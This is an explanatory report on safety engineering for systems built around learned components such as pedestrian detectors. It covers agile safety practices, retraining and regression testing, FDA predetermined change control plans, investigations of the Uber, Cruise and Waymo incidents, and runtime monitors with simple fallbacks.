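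Myklebust, Lyngby and Stålhane (2018), in *Agile practices when developing safety systems*, later adapted individual agile practices. They added a question to the daily meeting about whether the completed work affects safety. If someone says yes, those with the right knowledge stay behind to resolve the issue, and they call in a safety expert or the assessor if they cannot. Myklebust et al. also warn that continuous integration, in which developers constantly merge and test their changes, is harder for safety-critical software because the safety case may have to be finished and assessors may have to be involved.

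Up-front testing extends the idea of writing tests first to the whole list of requirements. In *Teams AND Up-Front Testing for Development of Safety-Critical Systems with Agile*, Maqsood, Guerra and colleagues propose that testers help write the requirements and prepare a test for each one before developers start on the feature. A requirement counts as done when its test passes. If the requirement changes, the team repeats every test that depends on it, directly or indirectly. Testers run the tests for a new feature by hand, then automate them so that later features cannot break it unnoticed.

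For the brake controller, one test would check that the car brakes fully when the radar gives 3.9 seconds to collision and the detector reports a pedestrian, and another would check that it doesn't brake at 4.1 seconds. If engineers raised the limit to 4.5 seconds, they would have to rewrite the second test and rerun every test of the car's braking. Maqsood and colleagues offer this as a pattern but did not test it. Their best figure comes from IBM, where a team that wrote tests first reported 40% fewer defects than in a product built the traditional way. Different people built the two products, so writing tests first may not explain the whole difference.

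### What the studies found

In *Safety-Critical Systems and Agile Development*, Kasauli, Knauss and colleagues (2018) mapped the research published up to 2017. They held a workshop with experts from six large Swedish companies to decide what to look for, then reduced 1,986 search results to 34 papers. The table lists the four benefits and four challenges that appeared in the most papers, leaving out ties for fourth place.

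| Benefit | Papers | Challenge | Papers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Closer involvement of customers and others | 5 | Heavy demand for documentation | 9 |
| Lower costs | 5 | Planning before development starts | 9 |
| Better quality | 4 | Standards that encourage step-by-step development | 6 |
| Better safety culture | 3 | Lack of trust in agile methods | 5 |

These figures show how often authors raised a topic, not how large a benefit or problem was. Selecting the papers also involved judgement. When several of the researchers rated the same 20 papers for relevance, their agreement was only moderate (kappa of about 0.6), and they settled differences by discussion. Papers before 2011 were mostly enthusiastic, while later ones reported more difficulties.

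The map is more useful for finding gaps. Eighteen papers recommended acceptance or unit tests, but only three discussed support for traceability. The companies at the workshop saw the greatest need for new ideas in long-term infrastructure, including traceability tools. They said that the many layers of requirements made it impossible to keep the safety requirements up to date during continuous development.

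*Challenges of Scaled Agile for Safety-Critical Systems* (Steghöfer, Knauss and colleagues, 2019) looks at companies where dozens of teams build one product. SafeScrum makes a single team responsible for safety and does not explain how to divide that responsibility among many teams. The researchers presented SafeScrum and a similar method to three experts, two from carmakers and one from a medical device company, and collected the problems the experts had met at work.

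The experts wanted living traceability, which means that developers create, update and delete trace links as part of their daily work. A tool could then show which tests and safety arguments a change affects. Without such a tool, companies put more changes than necessary through a costly formal procedure as a precaution. Different teams also keep their documents in different systems, so it is hard to give an auditor a consistent snapshot of the product on a given day.

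They also wanted continuous compliance, the ability to prove at any time that the current version meets the standards, but their organisations were not flexible enough for this. For example, a carmaker that changes a requirement may send its supplier a new document, and the supplier then has to update its own database and trace links by hand.

The participants checked and corrected the results, so the study reliably records what three experienced people find difficult, but it cannot show how common those difficulties are. It is also not fully independent of the mapping study, because Knauss worked on both, as well as on the interviews about training data and runtime monitors.

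Wang, Ramadani and Wagner (2017), in *An Exploratory Study on Applying a Scrum Development Process for Safety-Critical Systems*, observed fourteen students at the University of Stuttgart who spent a year building a smart home with a smoke alarm, an automatic door and a parking system. The students used ordinary Scrum for five three-week sprints and then added STPA (System-Theoretic Process Analysis), a hazard analysis method developed by Nancy Leveson. Analysts use STPA to look for control actions that would be unsafe, such as opening a door at the wrong moment, and can use it before the design is finished.

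The team identified six hazards and 15 safety requirements in the first sprint with STPA, and ten hazards and 24 requirements in the next. It dealt with three of the six hazards and six of the ten in the sprint that identified them. The students rated the process as slightly less agile than ordinary Scrum and said that the safety requirements arrived too late. The team chose these requirements at the sprint planning meeting, before it had settled the functional requirements, and sometimes began design and testing without any safety requirements. Some developers also thought that functions mattered more than safety requirements.

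For the second stage, the researchers placed a safety expert inside the team, kept another outside it, and had the two meet every week. They also added a planning meeting about a week before each sprint. Wang and colleagues conclude that safety improved, but their numbers are weak evidence for this. The team found fewer safety requirements in the first sprint after the changes than in the last sprint the researchers counted before the changes, apparently because it ran the analysis once instead of twice. The count depends on how much analysis people do, and could also rise because the product had become more dangerous. The study had no second team for comparison, and one of the researchers served as product owner and safety expert during the first stage.

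The finding about timing is more convincing because it explains how safety requirements get left out. Two practitioners at a German software company told the researchers that their teams already prepare requirements one sprint before they need them.

None of the three studies compared the in-service failures of products built with and without agile methods. They show that developers can fit safety work into short cycles, and where this is difficult, but not whether the products are safer.

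### Why learned components need iteration

Working in cycles is optional for developers of conventional software, but developers of a learned component have little choice, because they cannot tell what the data will support until they have trained a model. The National Academies recommend a round of exploratory data collection and training, from which engineers plot a learning curve of accuracy against the amount of data.

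Suppose a pedestrian detector misses 14% of pedestrians after training on 10,000 labelled examples and 10% after training on 20,000. If each doubling keeps reducing the miss rate by the same proportion, 40,000 examples will bring it to 7.1%, so a 7% target needs slightly more. This learning curve is an average over all pedestrians. Engineers need a separate curve for wheelchair users, and may not think of drawing one until they have seen the first results.

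Iteration continues after release because new things keep appearing on the road. The National Academies therefore call for an "outer loop" around the ordinary development process. In this loop, the system detects something unfamiliar, and engineers identify it and collect separate data for training and verification. They then retrain the detector and adjust other parts of the system, such as the path-planning software.

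The loop depends on detecting what is new. A network learns only the image features that help with its training task, so it can fail to distinguish a new object from familiar ones if they differ in other features. Engineers will therefore learn of some failures only from drivers or accident reports.

The National Academies' *Defense Software for a Contested Future* (2025) takes a similar view of software written with AI tools. It predicts that the prevailing approach will be iterative, with developers using the tool to work out the right requirements. A rough version that nobody would rely on can help people discover what they want. The report also says that existing assurance practices apply to software with learned parts, but concedes that design and code reviews may provide little evidence about a trained network.

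That limitation matters most when the network changes. The trace links from a detector's parameters lead to every requirement the detector serves, so even a small addition to the training data puts all its test results in doubt.

### One update of the pedestrian detector

Suppose an emergency braking system on the market fails to react to a person on an electric scooter, and the driver stops just in time. The detector reported nothing, so it recorded nothing unusual. The manufacturer learns of the event only because the car saves its camera images whenever the driver brakes hard and the system does not.

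The engineers find that the annotation guide never mentioned scooters, and that most labellers had left the riders unmarked. Nobody had decided whether a rider counted as a pedestrian. The team now requires the detector to report scooter riders, a requirement the engineers might not have written without the failure.

Before collecting data, the engineers carry out an impact analysis, which asks what else the change affects. A scooter travels at about 20 km/h and a walker at about 5. If a car and a scooter approach the same point at right angles and at steady speeds, the rider stays in the same direction from the camera all the way to the collision. With an image 752 pixels wide and a focal length of 1,000 pixels, the rider is inside the picture only if

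scooter speed / car speed ≤ 376 / 1,000

If neither the car nor a scooter rider travelling at 20 km/h brakes or turns, the camera sees the rider before a collision only when the car is travelling at 53 km/h or more. For a pedestrian, the minimum car speed is about 13 km/h. Retraining cannot remove this limit, so the engineers must either fit a wider lens or limit what they claim about scooters.

Labellers then mark the riders in the old images, including the test images, and the team collects new images of scooters at different distances and in different light. As long as a rider in the test images is labelled as background, a correct detection of that rider counts as a false alarm, so the old false-alarm rate is no longer a fair basis for comparison.

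The engineers then retrain the network and run a regression test, which compares the old and new versions on the same test images. Suppose 10,000 of the images show a pedestrian within 50 metres, and the old version misses 700 of them while the new one misses 650. The new version might detect 250 pedestrians that the old one missed, but miss 200 that the old one detected. If the images are independent, the standard error of the difference is then √(250 + 200), or about 21, so the improvement of 50 is unlikely to be due to chance.

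The team still needs to examine the 200 new misses. Suppose the set includes 500 children, of whom the old version missed 35. If the new version finds ten of those 35 but misses 60 children that the old version found, it misses 85 in total. The miss rate for children has then risen from 7% to 17%, although the overall rate has fallen. A team that looked only at the overall rate would release a detector that is better at detecting scooters but much worse at detecting children.

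The engineers add images of children, retrain the model and repeat the whole comparison, because retraining may also have changed the model's outputs on other images. They have now used the test images to choose between versions, so the figures in the safety case must come from a separate set that they don't use until the final evaluation.

Finally, they revise the safety case. The table compares the update with a change to one line of the brake controller.

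| Evidence | After a change to the controller | After retraining the detector |
|---|---|---|
| Proof that the controller meets its specification | Run the proof again | Still valid |
| Detector's miss rate for each group and condition | Still valid | Measure all of them again |
| Data requirements and annotation guide | Still valid | Revise them for scooters |
| Braking tests with the whole car | Repeat those that the change affects | Repeat all that involve the detector |
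| Failure-free use on the road | Supports the new version if the change has no effect on those situations | Directly supports only the old version |

The last row requires the most testing. Supporting a claim of at most one miss in 10,000 encounters takes 30,000 fresh encounters without a miss for each new version, so a manufacturer that retrained every month would need 360,000 a year. Engineers can still use the old record to reduce that number if they have good evidence that the new version is no worse, which the regression test is meant to provide.

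### Continuous safety cases

Teams that release often cannot write a new safety case each time. The experts in Steghöfer and colleagues' focus group wanted delta analysis, in which engineers reassess only the parts of the argument that a change affects. They did not know how large a change should be to require an update, or how to balance keeping the arguments current against the work involved. Myklebust and colleagues similarly build up what they call an agile safety case during development. In 2020, SINTEF, the Norwegian research institute behind SafeScrum, began extending that method to projects that combine development and operation in one continuing process.

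Delta analysis saves little work on the detector, since retraining affects all of its behaviour. It can save a great deal on everything else if the safety case is modular. Steghöfer and colleagues describe components with safety contracts, which state what each component guarantees and what it assumes about the others. The argument for the brakes would then rely only on the detector's guaranteed miss rates. As long as a new version of the detector meets the same guarantees, engineers can replace its module of the argument and leave the others unchanged.

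The contract has to be detailed, because the detector that misses 17% of children would satisfy a guarantee of at most 7% misses overall. It would fail separate limits for children, wheelchair users and scooter riders, but a contract with those limits still omits any group that nobody has thought of. The focus group's companies did not use the existing methods for modular safety cases. Steghöfer and colleagues suspect that these methods are too closely tied to particular designs or tools.

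### Updates approved in advance

A predetermined change control plan lets medical device makers update a learned component without applying for approval each time. The manufacturer describes future changes in the original application, and the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approves them together with the device. Significant changes to a device with AI traditionally needed a new application. *Scaling medical device regulatory science using large language models* reports that the FDA had authorised more than 1,247 such devices by mid-2025.

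The FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024) divides the plan into three parts. The description of modifications lists the specific changes the manufacturer intends to make. The modification protocol explains how the manufacturer will manage data, retrain the model, evaluate its performance and deliver the update. The impact assessment weighs the benefits and risks of the changes. The recommendations are not binding, so a manufacturer may propose another approach that satisfies the law. The FDA issued the current version in August 2025. In *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices*, lawyers Brown and Szewczyk (2025) point out that the guidance also explains when a change still requires a new application.

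Few devices had such plans at first. *Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices Authorized by the US Food and Drug Administration* reports that 28 of the 168 AI devices authorised in 2024, or about 17%, had one.

*Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System* (Tahamtani-Omran, Kalra and colleagues, 2026) describes an update made under one of these plans. Fibresolve examines chest scans for idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a disease that scars the lungs. The first version used only the scan. The second version adds a network that also takes the patient's age, sex and lung capacity, but it uses the first version if those details are missing. The team, which includes staff of the manufacturer, ran both versions on data from the same 300 patients, none of whom were in the training data.

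The new version of the software identified 44.6% of patients with the disease, up from 41.0%, and correctly cleared 88.0% of those without it, up from 86.6%. The two versions disagreed about only ten patients. The published rates imply that the new version classified eight of them correctly and the old version the other two. If the versions were equally good, a split at least that uneven would occur by chance about 11% of the time, so the test is weak evidence of an improvement.

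The plan required the new version to meet the original device's preset targets for both rates and to show that neither rate had fallen by ten percentage points or more. The new version passed the comparison easily, since the 95% confidence interval for the first rate allowed a loss of at most 1.2 points. But ten points is a generous margin. If the pedestrian detector had the same margin and no separate target, its miss rate could rise from 7% to almost 17%.

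Comparing each update with the originally authorised version is a useful safeguard. If each update only had to come within two points of the previous one, five updates could lose ten points without any of them failing. The developers also made a single planned change. Trying many versions on the 300 patients and keeping the best would have made the result look better than it was.

A similar plan could help a carmaker retrain a detector on more images of pedestrians from the same camera, with a limit on misses for each group. It would help less with a specification gap such as the scooter riders, because the manufacturer can describe only changes it foresees. A plan broad enough to allow any new kind of road user would leave the regulator little to assess in advance.

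### How fast to release

The best argument for fast iteration is that a known fault continues to endanger people while engineers test the correction. Myklebust and colleagues mention that Chinese researchers found a way to apply a Tesla's brakes remotely, and that Tesla fixed the vulnerability within two weeks. Waiting for an annual release could have left drivers at risk for longer. *Regulating digital surgery to balance safety and innovation*, a white paper for the surgeons' society SAGES, argues that without well-designed change control plans, regulatory bottlenecks could delay improvements that patients need.

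The case against agile development is that every release replaces a version engineers know with one they know less well. If a fleet meets 100,000 pedestrians a month, a version used for a year without missing one can support a claim of at most one miss in 400,000 encounters. With monthly releases, the strongest claim a version's own record can support is about one in 33,000. Time pressure also affects what developers focus on, and some of the Stuttgart students put functions ahead of safety even though safety was the subject of the project.

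Engineers can compare the two risks. Suppose a regression test on 30,000 representative encounters finds no new misses. Engineers can then be 95% confident that the update causes at most one new miss in 10,000 encounters, or ten a month for this fleet. If the known fault causes 200 misses a month and the update removes most of them, releasing it is clearly right. If the fault causes only two a month, engineers cannot tell from the test whether the update does more good than harm, and waiting to combine the correction with others would be better.

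Developers can release less often than they iterate. The goal in SafeScrum is to have working, tested code at the end of every sprint, but Myklebust and colleagues accept that safety-critical code will be ready to ship less often than other software. A detector team could likewise retrain every week to find out what its data lack but release only a few times a year, except to fix faults that are already endangering people.

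## Accident investigations and field records

Investigators find some specification gaps only after release, when something goes wrong and they work out what the engineers left out. They were writing records of such failures decades before cars had learned components, so the older records can be used to test whether specification gaps come from machine learning.

### Conventional control systems

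Britain's workplace safety regulator, the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), examined 34 incidents involving control systems and assigned each a primary cause. The most common was inadequate specification, at 44% (15 incidents), according to FMLink's *HSE publication helps FMs keep control systems safe*. Changes after commissioning accounted for 20%, design and implementation for 15%, operation and maintenance for 15%, and installation and commissioning for 6%. The HSE reprinted the analysis unchanged in *Out of control* (2003), but it dates from 1995, so hardly any of these systems can have contained a learned component.

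With only 34 incidents, the true share due to specification could be anywhere from about 29% to 61%, even if the HSE had drawn them at random. The booklet was also meant to show that obvious defects could have been prevented, so its selection favours incidents with an obvious defect.

Robyn Lutz of NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory worked from a more complete set of errors. *Analyzing software requirements errors in safety-critical embedded systems* (Colyer, 2017) summarises her study of 87 safety-related software errors from the Voyager spacecraft and 122 from Galileo, all of which testers had found during integration and system testing. For each error, Lutz identified the fault in the program, the human mistake behind it, and the weakness in the process that had made the mistake likely.

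In about half the cases (52% for Voyager and 47% for Galileo), the software had the required function but performed it wrongly, usually because developers had misunderstood a requirement. Nearly half of the safety-related errors of this type involved a requirement that nobody had written down. Errors that did not affect safety came more often from the design phase. Faults at the interfaces between components came overwhelmingly from poor communication between teams, often between software developers and systems engineers. Carmakers and their suppliers described much the same problem to interviewers thirty years later.

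Engineers also kept discovering requirements after launch. In *Operational Anomalies as a Cause of Safety-Critical Requirements Evolution*, Lutz and Mikulski looked at seven spacecraft whose software requirements changed because something had gone wrong in flight. To their surprise, the old requirements had rarely been incorrect. Most of the changes added new requirements.

A specification can also be complete and wrong. O'Reilly's *Chapter 33. Control* describes a plant that took its firefighting water from a supply with a low-pressure alarm. When someone shut off the supply by mistake, the water trapped in the pipe stayed under pressure, so the alarm never sounded. The alarm worked as specified, but its designers had wanted to know whether water was available.

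The same mistake contributed to an aircraft accident in Warsaw in September 1993. The software of a Lufthansa Airbus A320 allowed reverse thrust only when both main landing legs carried weight. It released the spoilers, wing panels that help slow the aircraft, only when both legs carried weight or the wheels were spinning fast. The pilots expected a crosswind, so they landed on the wet runway with one wing low. The right leg touched down about nine seconds before the left, and the wheels skimmed on the water instead of spinning up. By the time the software released the spoilers and reversers, the aircraft was about 1,500 metres along the 2,800-metre runway. It ran off the end, and two people died.

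In Jackson's terms, the requirement was to allow reverse thrust whenever the aircraft was on the runway, and the specification assumed that an aircraft on the runway has weight on both legs. The program met its specification throughout. Specification gaps therefore long predate machine learning. But once the accident had exposed the false assumption, engineers could write a better condition using signals the software already received, which is seldom possible for a pedestrian detector.

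### The Uber test vehicle in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a test car from Uber's self-driving division struck and killed a woman pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona, away from any crosswalk. The car was a Volvo fitted with Uber's own driving system, with an operator at the wheel to take over in an emergency. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates transport accidents but does not assign blame, reconstructed the last seconds before the crash from the car's data and published the result in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

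Uber's system detected objects with lidar, radar and cameras and classified each as a vehicle, a pedestrian, a bicyclist or "other". It then predicted each object's path from the usual goal of that kind of object and the object's previously detected positions. Whenever the classification changed, the system discarded the earlier positions. It gave "other" objects no goal and treated them as standing still. It also gave no explicit goal to a pedestrian away from a crosswalk, though it might still predict a crossing if it kept classifying the person as a pedestrian.

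It never classified the woman as a pedestrian at all:

| Seconds before impact | Classification | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Other | Standing still |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Standing still |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Straight ahead in the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternates between vehicle and other | Alternates between the two paths above |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Standing still |
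| 2.5 | Bicycle | Straight ahead in the next lane |
| 1.5 | Other | Standing still, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane |

At 1.5 seconds before impact, the system planned to steer around the pedestrian, but 0.3 seconds later that was no longer possible. The situation was now an emergency, which Uber defined as one that required braking harder than 7 m/s² or changing deceleration faster than 5 m/s³. In an emergency, the system suppressed braking for one second, without warning the operator, while it checked the hazard or the operator took over. Uber had added the delay because it worried about false alarms, which can cause the ghost braking that SMIRK's developers also had to guard against.

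After the one-second delay, the system still could not avoid the collision within its braking limits. Uber had not designed it to brake hard just to make an impact less severe, so it sounded an alert and began to slow the car gently. The operator had been looking down towards the centre console, where her phone was, until about a second before the impact. The car was travelling at about 63 km/h.

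The accident was already nearly unavoidable when the system began the one-second suppression of braking that attracted attention. With jerk limited to 5 m/s³, the brakes needed 1.4 seconds to reach the deceleration limit of 7 m/s², and only 1.2 seconds remained before impact. Braking immediately within those limits would have reduced the impact speed only to about 56 km/h. The car needed about 42 metres to stop from 71 km/h, so it had to start braking about 2.2 seconds before impact. By then the system had been tracking the woman for more than three seconds, but it classified her as a bicycle and predicted that it would travel alongside the car.

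The system could have done better even without classifying the pedestrian correctly. She had been moving steadily towards the car's lane, and a record of her positions would have shown this however the system classified her. Because the system discarded that history, a series of wrong labels, which engineers should expect from a learned component, became a failure of the whole car.

The NTSB attributes the system's failure to predict the pedestrian's path partly to a design that "did not include consideration for jaywalking pedestrians". Yet people elsewhere at Uber knew about such pedestrians. Operators told investigators that they routinely met people crossing away from crosswalks, and Uber trained operators on a closed course with motorised dummies that crossed the same way.

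Uber had also switched off the Volvo's own emergency brake while Uber's system was driving. The two systems' radars used the same frequencies, and the brakes had no rule for deciding between conflicting commands. Volvo later simulated the accident with 20 variations in how the woman walked. The emergency brake prevented the collision in 17 of them, and the car hit her at less than 16 km/h in the other three. The simulation assumed that the sensors worked perfectly.

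Before Uber returned to public roads in December 2018, it made these changes, among others:

- The system keeps an object's earlier positions when its classification changes.
- Crossing away from a crosswalk is a possible goal for a pedestrian.
- The one-second delay is gone, the brakes can build up four times as fast, and the system brakes hard even if it can only reduce the impact.
- Volvo's emergency brake stays on, with Uber's radars moved to another frequency.
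- Two people ride in each car, and a camera checks that the one at the wheel is watching the road.

In Uber's own simulation, the new software classified the woman as a pedestrian when she was 88 metres away and started braking in time to avoid her. This is evidence that the changes work for this accident, but much weaker evidence that they will work for the next person the software has trouble classifying.

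### The Cruise accident in San Francisco

On 2 October 2023, a car in San Francisco hit a woman and threw her into the path of a driverless car from Cruise, which General Motors then owned. The Cruise car hit her too. It stopped, then dragged her about six metres while pulling over. She survived with serious injuries.

Cruise hired the engineering consultancy Exponent to find the technical cause and the law firm Quinn Emanuel to review its dealings with regulators. Exponent found three errors, according to CarSifu's *How GM's Cruise robotaxi tech failures led it to drag pedestrian*. The car failed to detect where the woman was, misjudged which part of its body had hit her, and got its own position wrong. Fortune (2024) reports that the car had labelled the impact a side collision.

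Pulling over makes sense after a glancing blow from another vehicle, because a stationary car blocks traffic, but it is the wrong response when someone may be under the car. Exponent's account, as given in Fox Business' *Analysis reveals how GM's Cruise robotaxi struck and dragged pedestrian 20 feet*, suggests that the Cruise car had enough information to stay where it was. Its sensors had detected the other car hitting the woman, and its lidar-based detection lost her only afterwards. Engineers could have written a rule that stops the car from moving after a collision if a person who was just in front of it is now missing. To apply that rule, the software would have to keep track of people the detector no longer reports, which the Tempe car also failed to do.

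Cruise recalled 950 cars in November 2023 and changed the software so that they would remain stopped after a similar collision. California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) had already suspended Cruise's permits on 24 October, partly because, it said, the company had failed to disclose the dragging at a meeting the morning after the accident.

### Waymo's recalls

Waymo, Alphabet's driverless taxi company, operates on a much larger scale. Its recalls in 2024 and early 2025 followed collisions with a towed pickup truck, a utility pole, and gates and chains. A software recall is a formal report of a safety defect and does not have to bring cars back to a workshop. Waymo owns its cars and updates them itself.

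Waymo's December 2025 recall concerned how its cars behaved around school buses. American drivers must stop for a school bus with flashing red lights and an extended stop arm. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), Waymo reports that cars that had stopped or were stopping for a bus sometimes drove on before the bus had turned off its lights or folded its arm. In describing the defect, Waymo also mentions features that keep the cars from holding up priority vehicles.

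Since the Waymo cars had begun to stop, they had presumably recognised the school bus. The fault probably lay in deciding when to move again. Two reasonable requirements may have conflicted, with no adequate rule for which came first. *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Recalled After School Bus Violations* dates the faulty software to releases from 20 August 2025 until the release of 5 November. An update seems to have introduced the defect, and a regression test that included a stopped school bus might have caught it.

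Waymo finished installing the correction on 17 November 2025, before it filed the recall, but the school-bus violations continued. By late January the school district in Austin, Texas, had documented 23 of them with cameras on its buses, including some after the recall, according to Education Week (2026). The NTSB opened an investigation that covers incidents on 12 and 14 January. In November 2026 NHTSA, the federal road-safety regulator, opened a query covering 2,895 cars to examine whether the correction had been adequate (Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) reported the opening). Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the* (2026) points out that, according to NHTSA's filing, most of the incidents the agency had identified occurred after 17 November 2025. Waymo replies that it has had no citations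 since March.

Waymo's cars could slow down for standing water on higher-speed roads and then drive into it. While engineers worked on a permanent remedy, Waymo reduced the cars' operational domain by tightening the weather limits on its service and updating its maps. NHTSA records that every affected car had these changes by 20 April 2026.

Closed freeway lanes have been harder to deal with. Waymo issued a recall in June 2026 after several incidents in which its cars drove past ramp-closure signs and into construction zones, according to CBS News' *Waymo recalls thousands of robotaxis after some vehicles entered freeway construction zones*. In November California's DMV barred Waymo from the state's freeways because three cars had entered closed construction zones near Burlingame on separate occasions and a fourth had tried to get past a police car that was deliberately slowing traffic, according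 to The Machine Record's *Waymo filed two NHTSA software recalls covering its robotaxis*.

Days later, Waymo filed two more recalls covering all 4,488 of its cars, according to *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026). One concerned closed freeway lanes. Waymo knew of no collisions or injuries from that fault but was still developing a remedy. The other concerned cars that did not stay stopped when police officers directed traffic by hand, and Waymo had reportedly already installed an update.

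### Kinds of gap and places of fault

The table sorts these cases by the kind of specification gap and by where the fault lay. The Uber case appears twice because it combined two different gaps.

| Case | Behaviour that people needed | Kind of gap | Where the fault lay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Airbus in Warsaw | Allow reverse thrust with only one leg firmly down | Omitted | Specification of conventional code |
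| Uber, path prediction | Expect people to cross anywhere, and remember where they were | Omitted | Surrounding code and organisation |
| Uber, classification | Recognise a person pushing a bicycle | Probably left open by the training data | Learned component |
| Cruise | Stay still if someone may be under the car | Omitted | Perception and surrounding code; organisation for the disclosure |
| Waymo, school buses | Stay stopped until the bus has finished | Probably omitted: which requirement comes first | Probably the decision to move off |
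| Waymo, flooded roads | Keep out of dangerous water | Hard to state in terms of sensor data | Unclear |
| Waymo, closed lanes | Keep out of a lane that workers have closed | Hard to state in terms of sensor data | Unclear |
| Waymo, hand signals | Obey an officer's gestures | Hard to state in terms of sensor data | Unclear |

Several of these entries are judgements. Uber's classifier probably had few examples of people walking bicycles across dark roads, but the changing labels do not prove it. The public documents on Waymo describe what the cars did but seldom identify which part of the software was responsible. Modern driving systems may also use learned components to plan the car's movements, so "the decision to move off" is not necessarily made by ordinary code.

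The Uber and Cruise accidents both involved a situation that engineers could have described in advance but that the system did not properly account for. Engineers in a hazard workshop could have asked what happens if someone crosses here, or if a person is under the car, without defining a pedestrian in pixels. Learned perception contributed to both accidents by producing wrong or missing reports, which the surrounding software then handled badly. Conventional safety engineering has methods for dealing with such failures, including the kind of redundancy Uber gave up when it switched off Volvo's automatic emergency braking.

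The last three rows differ because the requirement was already known: a car should keep out of a closed lane. But road crews close lanes with cones, signs, barriers, parked lorries or a person waving, in countless arrangements. A rule that covers one arrangement does not cover the next, which may be why Waymo was still looking for a remedy five months after its first recall for construction zones. A ban on freeway driving removes the hazard in the meantime but does not fill the gap in the specification.

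### Exposure and the choice of what to investigate

None of these records gives a failure rate, because they don't include the number of occasions on which the failure could have happened. The school-bus cases show that a count alone can mislead. According to NHTSA's figures, Waymo's cars were covering about two million miles a week in late 2025. At that pace, they drove about 25 million miles with the faulty software between 20 August and 17 November, and would have driven about 100 million in the year after the correction. If half the incidents fell in each period, the rate per mile would have dropped by three-quarters.

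That does not show that the correction worked, either. School holidays reduce the number of buses, Waymo has expanded to new cities, and people report more incidents once they have read about the first. The right denominator for the incident rate is the number of times a Waymo car encountered a stopped school bus, and miles driven are a poor substitute.

A clean record can also mislead. Uber's cars had driven the Tempe route about 50,000 times before the accident. By the 3/p rule, that many independent trips without a death support an upper limit of only about one death in 17,000 trips. Uber's records also listed 37 earlier crashes and incidents in self-driving mode, and in 33 of them another vehicle had hit the test car. None involved a test car hitting a pedestrian, so someone who looked for hazards only in that list would have worked on rear-end collisions.

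Investigators' findings also depend on where they look. The NTSB named the operator's failure to watch the road as the probable cause in Tempe and listed Uber's poor risk assessment and oversight as contributing factors. Polish investigators likewise ranked the crew's decisions ahead of the design of the braking logic in Warsaw. An engineer who counted only primary causes would record two human errors and no specification gaps. The HSE, which set out to study control systems, assigned nearly half its cases to specification. Leveson found the opposite problem in her review of spacecraft accidents, where the investigators behind several official reports blamed the software but never investigated how people had developed it.

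Commissioned reports have further limits. Smith (2024) notes that Quinn Emanuel's clients include both Cruise and GM, and that its report quotes Cruise's internal discussions at length but none of GM's. Even with their access to Cruise, investigators could not establish exactly what its remote assistance staff had seen on the night of the accident. Summaries add further errors. Luu compared the Quinn Emanuel report with five news stories about it and concluded that four were probably written by people who had not read it.

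Many failures never reach an investigator. NHTSA (2025) opened its school-bus investigation because of a media report about a single incident, and reasoned from Waymo's mileage that there had probably been others. Austin's count is high partly because its buses carry cameras, and a city without them might have had just as many violations and recorded none. The district could calculate a violation rate if it also used the cameras to count the Waymo cars that stopped and waited.

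## Case reports of systems built around a learned component

After the accident in Tempe, Uber left Volvo's own emergency brake switched on as a backup for its self-driving system. Engineers who cannot fully specify a learned component can plan for such a backup from the start. They restrict the operational domain, give the component a narrow task and check it with a runtime monitor. When the monitor raises an alarm, the system switches to a simple fallback action that engineers can specify completely.

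Three published systems use versions of this design. ACAS Xu is a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft, SMIRK is the demonstrator emergency brake, and the third system uses a camera to help an aircraft find the runway. All three learned components are demonstrations, and no regulator has approved them.

| System | Narrow task | Limits on use | Monitor | Fallback |
|---|---|---|---|---|
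| ACAS Xu with a safety net | Choose one of five turn advisories | Encounters covered by an existing table | List of situations that the network gets wrong | The table's own advisory |
| SMIRK | Decide whether the object ahead is a pedestrian | Empty country road in clear daylight | Check for unfamiliar images, and simple rules | Leave the braking to the driver |
| Vision-based landing | Find the four corners of a runway | Images cropped to the runway | Check for runway features inside the network | Discard the estimate |

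### Monitors and their arithmetic

Monitors in conventional software apply rules, for example to detect a crashed program or a car that has left its operational domain. Predicting that a network is about to give a wrong answer is a different problem. In *Practical Solutions for Machine Learning Safety in Autonomous Vehicles*, Mohseni, Pitale and colleagues (2020) review ways to build monitors that make this prediction, and call the overall strategy "safe fail". The network's own confidence score is a poor basis for the prediction, because networks tend to be overconfident and can be wrong with high confidence on unfamiliar data.

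Another method runs the network many times with random parts switched off and raises an alarm if the answers vary. Researchers who tried this on a steering network needed 128 runs per image. At SMIRK's ten images a second, that would leave less than 0.8 milliseconds for each run. Mohseni and colleagues instead trained a second network to predict the first one's errors.

Suppose a detector misses one pedestrian in 1,000 and a monitor catches 95% of the misses. If the monitor's failures have nothing to do with the detector's, one pedestrian in 20,000 remains undetected. But darkness or a dirty lens can defeat both. Let p be the detector's miss rate, c the share of misses the monitor normally catches, and s the share of misses whose cause also blinds the monitor. The remaining miss rate is

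p × [s + (1 − s)(1 − c)]

| Misses that also blind the monitor | Pedestrians still missed |
|---|---|
| None | 1 in 20,000 |
| 5% | 1 in 10,300 |
| 10% | 1 in 6,900 |
| 25% | 1 in 3,500 |
| 50% | 1 in 1,900 |

In the last row, a monitor that caught every other miss would improve the result only to one in 2,000. Engineers would gain more from a monitor that uses a different sensor than from a better monitor of the same images. They also have to test the parts together, as Bensalem and colleagues recommend.

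A monitor doesn't necessarily reduce the amount of testing. To show with 95% confidence that it catches 95% of the detector's misses, testers must see it catch 59 in a row. A detector that misses one pedestrian in 1,000 produces that many misses in about 59,000 encounters. Directly testing that the combined system misses no more than one pedestrian in 20,000 takes almost as many encounters, 60,000. Testers save effort only if they can collect misses faster than they occur in ordinary use, or if the monitor is simple enough to verify by conventional means.

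False alarms limit which fallback a system can use. If the monitor also rejects 1% of the detector's correct answers, 100,000 encounters produce 95 useful alarms and 999 false ones, or about ten false alarms for each useful one. A warehouse vehicle can stop at every alarm, but a car on a motorway cannot brake hard that often.

### ACAS Xu and its reference table

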